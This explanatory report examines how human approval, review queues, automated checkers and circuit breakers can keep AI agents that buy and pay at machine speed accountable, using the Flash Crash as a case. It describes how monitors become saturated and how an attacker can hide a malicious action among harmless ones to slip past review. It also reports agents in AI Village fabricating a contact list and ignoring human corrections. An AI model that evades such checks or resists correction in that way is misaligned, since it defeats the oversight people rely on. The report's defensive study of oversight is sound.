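# Accountability when AI agents transact faster than people can review

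## What accountability requires, and three ways speed defeats it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Businesses and consumers have begun to use agents to compare prices, negotiate terms, place orders and pay for them. When a transaction goes wrong, the people it harms rely on safeguards much older than the software: managers approve purchases, banks reverse card payments, courts hear claims, and customers warn others through bad ratings. Nearly all of these developed when somebody could be expected to notice a problem and act in time. An agent that places hundreds of orders an hour leaves much less time for that, though how much less depends on which steps have to wait for a person.

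An agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that browses the web for a user, picks the items and completes the checkout. A script that reorders printer paper every month is not an agent, because it plans nothing.

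An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the other side of the transaction, which may be a person, an organisation or an organisation's agent. If a law firm's agent buys paper from a wholesaler's sales agent, the law firm is the buying agent's principal, and the wholesaler and its agent are the counterparty.

### An actor, a forum and five steps

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue of an institution. Bovens, writing about European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether it applied. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted on the possibility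 of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone does not meet his definition either, because publishing a record does not oblige any particular person to examine it. Operators of AI agents can easily log every action, but even a complete log does not provide accountability in Bovens's sense if nobody has a duty to read it.

Software fits awkwardly into the role of actor because, as Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and liability do not deter an agent whose identity may be gone by tomorrow. Cranefield and Oren (2026) are more hopeful. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, they ask how agents might give accounts to one another and demand them. The two views are partly compatible. An agent could produce the explanation, perhaps in more detail than an employee would, but somebody with money still has to pay the refund or the fine, and in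 practice that is the principal. Gabriel and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022. A tribunal held the airline to the offer fifteen months later.

Bovens divided account-giving into three stages: the actor informs, the forum questions, and the forum judges. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides it similarly, into explanation, then debate, then consequences. Both start rather late for transactions by AI agents. They suit a minister explaining a failed policy, where the forum already knows about the failure and the policy has usually run its course. A faulty purchasing agent may still be buying while people argue about it, so it helps to use five steps: notice, stop, reconstruct, decide and repair.

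Noticing means that someone in a position to object learns that something may be wrong. Cranefield and Oren observe that the party receiving an account has to decide when to call for one, which it can hardly do about an event it has not heard of. Stopping means ending the conduct so that the harm does not grow. Bovens includes something similar among his consequences, a forum's power to veto an actor's decision, but with software the intervention has to come much earlier.

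Reconstructing means establishing what happened, including attribution, which is finding out which agent caused the outcome and which principal answers for it. Much of this step depends on earlier choices, because an actor that may have to give an account must choose what information to keep before anything goes wrong. Deciding means judging whether the conduct broke a rule or an agreement, and who bears the cost.

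Repair covers more than punishment. Cranefield and Oren take four kinds of remedy from work on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating the victim, and changing the system so that the error does not recur. Current agent software seems weakest at repair. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of agent systems and related governance research, found many ways to retry a failed task, but only two items that clearly described recovery or rollback. Retrying helps to finish a task, but it does not unsend an email or take back a refund, and it may make the damage worse. The gap is worst for people who never delegated anything to the agent, who in commerce are the counterparties, because they may have no access to its interface or records.

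### What a slow response costs

The time from the start of a fault to the moment something stops it is the response delay. It spans the first two steps, notice and stop. The value that the agent commits in the meantime is the exposure:

exposure = transactions per hour × average value × hours of delay

Suppose a buyer's agent places 600 orders an hour, averaging $50 each, with sellers' agents. If a fault runs for four hours before anyone stops it, the exposure is 600 × $50 × 4, or $120,000, across 2,400 orders. If it begins at five on a Friday afternoon and nobody stops it until the office opens at nine on Monday, it runs for 64 hours and the exposure is $1.92 million. An automatic stop after fifteen minutes would limit the exposure to $7,500.

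The loss can be smaller than the exposure. If the fault affects one order in twenty, the four-hour case contains 120 bad orders worth $6,000, and the buyer may recover some of that. Someone still has to find the 120 among the 2,400, possibly with the help of hundreds of sellers who each keep their own records, so the work of reconstruction grows with the exposure even when the loss does not. The loss can also exceed the exposure, for instance if the buyer has promised the goods to its own customers. The formula also assumes a steady rate. If agents react to one another, the rate may climb during the fault, and one would have to add up the value committed in each short interval.

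The formula is crude, but it separates three things a principal can change. The principal can cap the rate, cap the value of each order, or shorten the delay, and the caps work even if nobody notices anything wrong.

### Too quick, too many, too final

A single act can be over before a person could react to it. Online advertising exchanges clear their auctions in milliseconds, and in the Flash Crash of May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. On a smaller scale, if the buyer's agent misreads a pack size and orders 5,000 cartons instead of 50, the mistake is complete once the seller's agent accepts. Closer monitoring does not help, because there is no time to intervene. The decision has to be made beforehand, in a form that software can enforce, such as a hard limit on size, rate or loss that sits outside the agent's own model. *Law at the Speed of AI*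 (2026), a proposal for legal instruments that software can carry out, centres on the same idea. A responsible person makes compliance decisions in advance, and the system then raises alerts, applies constraints before a breach and revokes an agent's authority. Such limits catch only the mistakes somebody foresaw, so a cap that stops an order for 5,000 cartons would still allow one for 50 cartons of the wrong paper.

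Volume is a different problem, and it can overwhelm reviewers even when each negotiation is slow. An agent that runs 100 negotiations in parallel, each lasting ten minutes, also completes 600 an hour. A person could comfortably follow any one of them. But if a proper check takes two minutes, one reviewer gets through 30 orders an hour, and the buyer needs 20 reviewers working without breaks. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation, the state in which agents act faster than their reviewers can meaningfully examine what they do. Slowing each negotiation doesn't help if the agent opens more of them. Instead, the buyer can send only the risky orders to people, check a sample of the rest, or limit the agent's total output to what its reviewers can manage.

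Finality is the point after which the system that carried out a transaction can no longer undo it. A hypothetical case in Reid and colleagues shows that finality can cause problems even with a single, slow transaction. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware when it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit partway through a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. By then the seller may be allocating stock or shipping goods, and the company cannot reverse the purchase on its own. Its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A second check of the agent's authority just before closing would have prevented this. A clearance period, which is a fixed wait between agreement and finality during which a principal can object, might also have prevented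 it.

These remedies are poor substitutes for one another, so a principal who diagnoses the problem simply as "speed" can easily choose the wrong one. A 24-hour clearance period on the buyer's orders would give people time, but it would also leave 14,400 orders pending at any moment, and the extra time would help little without a way to identify the bad ones. Twenty diligent reviewers who read completed orders cannot call back payments that are already final. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, stops further orders but does not undo those already completed.

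### Where existing mechanisms wait for people

Most prevention and correction of bad transactions relies on seven mechanisms, each of which requires somebody to read, react or deliberate at some point. The durations here are rough orders of magnitude for ordinary practice, and they vary considerably between contracts, card networks and countries.

| Mechanism | Step that assumes human time | Usual duration |
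|---|---|---|
| Approval | Decide, in advance: a reviewer reads and understands a proposed action | Seconds to minutes for each item, hours once a queue forms |
| Halt | Notice and stop: an operator sees an alarm and cuts off the agent | Minutes with someone on duty, otherwise until the next working day |
| Cancellation | Notice: the principal checks an order before the period for withdrawing ends | Hours to a few weeks |
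| Payment dispute | Notice and decide: the payer spots a wrong charge, and a bank weighs the evidence | Weeks to months |
| Reputation | Notice: earlier customers report misconduct and later ones read the reports | Days to months |
| Arbitration | Reconstruct and decide: the parties assemble evidence for an arbitrator | Months, sometimes more than a year |
| Lawsuit | Reconstruct and decide: lawyers gather evidence and a judge rules | Months to years |

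The longest of these delays don't necessarily matter most. A two-year lawsuit adds nothing to the exposure if something stopped the agent after ten minutes. A payment dispute usually ends much sooner, but if the buyer relied on it alone and first noticed the fault in a monthly statement, thirty days at $30,000 an hour would bring the exposure to $21.6 million. No sensible firm would run an agent that way, but the comparison suggests that machine speed does most of its damage at the notice and stop steps, and that slow rulings are tolerable when those two steps work. Even then, records can disappear and a counterparty can run out of money while a forum deliberates.

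Reputation has its own weakness, called reputation lag, which is the delay between an agent's misconduct and when other counterparties can see it. During that delay, the agent can keep using its good score to get new transactions.

### How far deployment has gone

In late 2026, consumers' use of agents to buy things is growing very fast from a very small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) gives the most direct measure because Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online merchants, counts orders that agents completed themselves. From 26 to 30 November, these orders ran at 197 times their 2025 peak-season level on its network. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. Over half of the agent orders in the week to 29 November came from Muse, which Meta had introduced only in September. Forter does not publish the share of all orders that agents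 placed, which could still be tiny despite the 197-fold increase.

Other figures are consistent with this. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% over the year, but this counts visits, and a person may still make the purchase. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts AI assistants below 1% of retailers' web traffic, and a finding that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. Their caution has some basis, since when the card network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The infrastructure is arriving anyway. In November OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets,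 so the customer decides in advance instead of approving each purchase.

Payments between machines have reached much higher volumes at much lower values. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain owned by the crypto company Coinbase. Most buy a single use of an online service. The service replies to a request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs and pays with no person involved. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Chainalysis data, such payments run at about five a second, and 87% of those on Base were for ten cents or less. Including other blockchains, the total is some 165 million payments worth just over $50 million, or about 30 cents each on average. These figures show that high volume does not by itself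 create high exposure. Five payments a second is 18,000 an hour, far more than anyone could review, but at the average value the whole network commits only around $5,500 an hour. The buyer with 600 orders commits more than five times as much.

Businesses are more conservative. In the industry consultations that Reid and colleagues summarise as a snapshot of mid-2026, the two dominant patterns were internal agents whose output a person or program can check and customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. Organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and other agents negotiate freight rates, but the other side is still mostly human. A buyer's agent that trades with sellers' agents all day is therefore ahead of common practice in procurement, though only a small step from existing systems.

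### One organisation, a shared rulebook, the open internet

Whether the five steps can work also depends on how much authority the two sides have in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

In the simplest arrangement, called singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can require logs from all of them, withdraw any agent's permissions and restore its own records to an earlier state. If its purchasing agent and its budgeting agent conflict, the same management is responsible for both. The organisation can take all five steps itself, but it still has to build the tools for them, and the volume of activity can overwhelm its reviewers.

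Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept a common rulebook, written by a marketplace operator or by the participants themselves. An agreement sets out obligations, liability and how to handle disputes. Shared infrastructure provides things like identities and message formats. The buyer with 600 orders an hour most plausibly trades in such a marketplace. It can stop its own agent but not a seller's, and it cannot reverse a deal alone once the deal has crossed the boundary between organisations. It must rely on cooperation, contractual procedures or the law, all of which Reid and colleagues describe as operating "at human or legal speed". Reconstructing what happened is also harder, because each organisation's logs end at its own border unless the rulebook provides a way to join them. The rulebook can also impose a clearance period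 or name an arbitrator in advance.

On the open internet no authority governs both parties to a transaction, and a forum in Bovens's sense may not exist. Nobody has the standing to issue identities to every agent, so one that cheats can return under another name. Nobody can halt activity across platforms either. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers and software registries can roll back a bad release, but Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to combine such mechanisms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt and interrupted everyone's business. An organisation deploying agents here can confine them to narrow tasks with little power to do harm, or give them wider scope but let them deal only with counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option relies on registries and reputation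 systems that are still immature.

Firms can move from one setting to another without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers changes its setting when a customer sends an agent instead. There is a shared rulebook if that customer has signed in and accepted terms that also bind the agent, but an anonymous visitor's agent belongs to the open internet. On Forter's network, the share of agent orders placed through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would, rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. The rest of that week's agent orders used checkout protocols designed for agents. A shop that receives an agent's order through its ordinary pages may have no agreement with the agent's operator, and may not know that an agent placed the order.

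## Human approval and review

A shop has little control over whether its customers send agents, but a buyer can decide how closely people check its own agent. Someone can approve each order before the agent places it, supervise the agent while it works, or review orders afterwards. Only approval can prevent a particular bad order, because the agent commits nothing until the reviewer agrees. Supervision can stop a fault partway, so the buyer may lose only the first few orders. Later review can't stop an order unless a clearance period is still running, but it can start a repair and keep the fault from recurring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual names for similar roles: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate results.

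Supervision works fairly well when one person watches one agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, often because they ended the task as soon as it did something unexpected. However, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. A supervisor falls much further behind when an agent runs 100 negotiations at once, so oversight depends mostly on approval and later review.

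### Review as a queue

At 30 checks an hour each, 20 reviewers can only just match the buyer's 600 orders. In practice they are too few, because orders bunch together and a reviewer cannot save up a quiet minute for the next rush. The simplest queueing model assumes that orders arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that one reviewer takes the orders in turn. The average time an order spends in the system, including the review itself, is then

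average time in hours = 1 / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

The delay is 20 minutes at 27 orders an hour and 60 minutes at 29, so two extra orders an hour triple it.

| Orders arriving per hour | Reviewer's busy time | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
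| 36 | 100% | No stable average | Grows by about 6 an hour |

A 21st reviewer gives the buyer a little spare capacity, but how much this helps depends on how the work is arranged. If the software assigns orders at random to 21 separate queues, each reviewer receives about 28.6 an hour and the average order takes 42 minutes. If all 21 reviewers draw from one shared queue, the average falls to about three and a half minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. With only 15 reviewers, the backlog grows by 150 orders an hour however the work is arranged. After an eight-hour day, 1,200 orders are waiting, and the newest will wait two hours and forty minutes.

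The effect of these delays depends on whether a person checks an order before or after it is placed. An order that waits for approval commits no money, though the seller's offer may lapse. If review comes afterwards, the agent keeps buying while its earlier orders sit in the queue, and it can commit another $30,000 for each hour that passes before anyone can notice a fault.

### Why a staffed queue can still fail

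In the model, every case gets two minutes of attention, but real reviewers can clear a backlog by reading less carefully, and the queue then looks healthy. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight saturation can persist unnoticed for a long time before any specific failure gets through.

The best data on how people treat approval requests concern coding agents, mostly Claude Code, which is made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when they have something larger to judge. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off entirely.

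Experience makes people less inclined to approve each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to active monitoring. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions steer the work, so they are weak evidence of how often a supervisor would catch a dangerous action.

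In a controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. But other evidence also suggests that manual approval is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request was too unclear for an informed decision, for instance because it showed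 a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. Constant approval by staff may therefore be a poor reason for a company to widen an agent's powers.

Even an alert reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary information. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell less among very experienced radiologists, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

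Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while good advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements. Time pressure did not make such lapses more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and military cadets in 3.9%, and both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad. Motivation may explain the smaller effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work, although the radiologists are an exception. The *International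 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. An approval screen creates the same problem if approving takes one click and rejecting requires filling in a form.

People reviewing agents' work catch visible faults more reliably than hidden ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced either correct code, a visible failure, or a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, typically because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. An order for the wrong grade of paper, at a normal price from a normal supplier, is a similar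 silent defect.

Detection is even harder when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of cases. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. This low-prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

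As the agent improves, each remaining error therefore becomes harder to catch, although fewer get through overall. At Wolfe's rates, reviewers checking 1,000 cases would miss 35 of 500 errors if half the cases contained one, and three of ten if only 1% did. At two minutes per case, the review takes over 33 hours, which at the 1% rate is nearly five hours for each of the seven errors caught. Visual search is only a rough stand-in for reading purchase orders, but the two tasks would have to differ greatly for those hours to be worthwhile on $50 orders.

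### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene or override it. The EU has postponed this requirement through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

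Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The GDPR elsewhere gives an organisation a month to respond to a person's request, but that deadline does not govern how much attention the case receives. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. One employee who approved 600 orders an hour, at six seconds each, would break no numerical rule in either article. A regulator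 could still argue that such oversight was not effective, or that the decision was automated in practice.

The buyer's orders for paper probably fall outside both laws. The AI Act's list of standalone high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and the GDPR protects individuals, not companies. For much trade between businesses, the standard of review therefore comes from contracts and the company's own policy.

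Lawmakers could require a person to approve every action, but Anthropic argues that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its figures still support its doubts about mandatory approval, since requiring approval does little good if reviewers refuse only one dangerous command in seven. The figures also suggest that it would be better to regulate how many errors reviewers catch.

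### Giving reviewers less to read

The most direct way to protect reviewers' attention is to cap their workload. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and risk level, and tracking measures such as queue age and time per case. If the load passes the ceiling, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or calls in more reviewers. With a ceiling of 25 cases an hour per reviewer, the buyer would need 24 reviewers to check every order. If it had only five, it would have to limit the agent to 125 orders an hour, giving up some of the speed for which it adopted the agent.

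*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to illustrate why a reviewer might do better with fewer cases. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of cases and then becomes steadily less reliable. An automatic guard scored 125 proposed actions for risk and sent some or all of them to the reviewer. When the reviewer's capacity was 25 cases, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through, and sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Both figures are high because Turan chose hard cases and the guard was weak. The improvement from sending fewer cases follows from the assumed fatigue, so it needs to be confirmed with real reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 requests.

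Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A dishonest seller might try this with a stream of trivial changes that each need the buyer's approval.

Risk tiers reduce reviewers' load by sending them only the actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. This looks very promising for software, where Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API were irreversible. The proportion is likely to be far higher in commerce, because a buyer cannot undo an accepted order on its own. Buyers would have to sort orders by other criteria, such as value, whether the supplier is new, or whether the goods are returnable.

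Sorting by a general judgement of risk is less reliable. Turan had three AI-simulated reviewers with different temperaments label the same 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately: the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe and the cautious one 45. To avoid missing any dangerous action, the guard had to flag nearly all the safe ones too. Fixed criteria avoid some of this disagreement, but no sensible value threshold would catch a fault that makes one in twenty $50 orders wrong, because each order is too small to trigger review.

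Companies can also ask people to approve plans instead of individual transactions, since users reject plans much more often than single commands. A manager might review a weekly purchasing plan with quantities, suppliers and a budget, and let the agent place the orders within it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have converged on forms of oversight that include reviewing plans before execution and letting people modify a proposed action rather than only accept or refuse it. Someone still has to check that the agent follows the plan.

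Random sampling can do that cheaply, provided the fault is common. If a share *p* of orders is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* orders contains at least one bad order is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one order in twenty is bad, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad order. A single reviewer needs about two hours to check the sample, and the agent commits some $60,000 in that time. If the reviewer overlooks 30% of the bad orders, the sample has to grow to 85, which takes nearly three hours to check. If only one order in a thousand is bad, even a perfect reviewer would need to check about 2,995 orders, which would take about 100 hours. Sampling therefore suits widespread, repetitive faults in cheap orders, but it is nearly useless against a rare, expensive fault, which risk tiers are more likely to catch.

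### Planted errors

The company can't tell from any of these measures whether its reviewers are any good. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar with the Threat Image Projection system, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, notifies screeners at once when they have spotted one, and identifies those who need more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

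Planting errors may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback to each block of 250 real ones raised the share of real targets that students found, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. If a company plants only inflated prices, its reviewers may get better at noticing those but not wrong specifications.

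The wider evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts an earlier series of seven attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback on their accuracy, apparently because repeated confirmation that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. It may therefore be safer to give reviewers feedback only on the planted orders, not on routine approvals.

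Planted cases also take up reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues used one for every five real cases. At that ratio, a reviewer with 27 real orders an hour would face more than 32 cases in total and fall permanently behind. Measuring reviewers' performance, which is the better-supported reason to use planted cases, requires far fewer.

### Automated reviewers

Software can check every order without a queue or fatigue. In Claude Code's automatic mode, simple rules allow actions with little potential for harm, and a separate AI model checks the rest before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this check as having two stages. In a test on 10,000 real actions, a quick filter, tuned to err toward blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced that share to 0.4%. At 600 orders an hour, the filter alone would produce 51 false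 alarms an hour, too many for one person to handle. Using both stages would reduce that to between two and three, which one person could handle.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17%. In most of these misses, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorised it. A purchasing reviewer would face the same difficulty, because "Restock the office" is an instruction to buy something but does not obviously authorise a two-year supply contract.

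The main objection to automated review is that similar models share blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator may make errors correlated with those of the system it evaluates, or defer to it. Two reviewers that each miss 11% of bad orders would both miss about 1.2% if their errors were independent, but 11% if they missed the same orders.

Using models from different companies helps only somewhat. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called AI Village in which four agents from more than one company were organising an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts, another created an empty file with a matching name, and all four then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly corrected them.

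A reviewer can see different information from the agent, even if the underlying models are alike. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the checker, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. Anthropic found that including this material made the checker worse at catching agents that overstepped. The AI Village agents might have stopped the error early if they had checked for a source behind the file instead of relying on one another's belief in it. For purchases, a checker could compare the order with the original request and the supplier's catalogue without reading the buying agent's reasons. Hard limits, which involve no AI judgement, can catch some of the errors that both models miss.

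A second reply is that people have blind spots too, and may miss the same things the machine does. Anthropic's figures give a rough measure of this overlap. The automated reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those, so adding them to the automated check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. These testers were habituated reviewers, and a careful expert would presumably catch more. Anthropic says that automatic mode does not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

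The replies justify automated review for routine orders, but they don't remove the risk of a shared mistake. A company can measure that risk by giving the automated checker and the human reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many both miss. The result will change over time, because people who see only occasional exceptions lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight needs, and Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people to maintain those skills. For the buyer, reserving 5% of orders would mean 30 an hour, which is one reviewer's entire capacity.

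## Automatic halts and hard limits

A reviewer who spots a bad order still has to stop the agent that placed it. Securities markets have long used circuit breakers at exchanges and hard limits at brokers to stop software while it is running. US regulators tightened the rules on both after a crash in 2010. Two years later a broker lost $460 million, partly because no software enforced its limits.

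### The Flash Crash of 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 amid worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index that trade on an electronic exchange owned by CME Group. The company used an algorithm that sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what happened next in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of the report.

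High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold some 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. With few other buyers around, they began to resell contracts rapidly to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm set its pace by trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose, although the market had arguably not absorbed its earlier orders. It finished the whole sale in about 20 minutes. When the same company had previously made a sale of similar size, partly by hand and with algorithms that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

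By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The last drop in price was too quick for anyone to react to. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, described a fall of 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. At 2:45:28 a CME program called Stop Logic paused the market for five seconds. It guards against a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. Buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and soon began to climb.

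The joint report treats this as evidence that a pause can work. One event cannot prove it, since buyers might have returned at such low prices without the pause. But the large seller's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on it stopping.

The pause covered only the futures market, and the trouble in individual shares was just beginning. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond set thresholds, and staff then had to decide whether to resume. Some firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Sell orders kept arriving and sometimes met only placeholder quotes, so some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

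Each firm's pause was sensible on its own. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits. He also reported that some familiar warning signs were missing. Total buying interest in the E-Mini had dwindled all day, but the orders closest to the current price, which traders could see, had remained stable through most of the afternoon. A circuit breaker based only on those orders would have tripped late or not at all.

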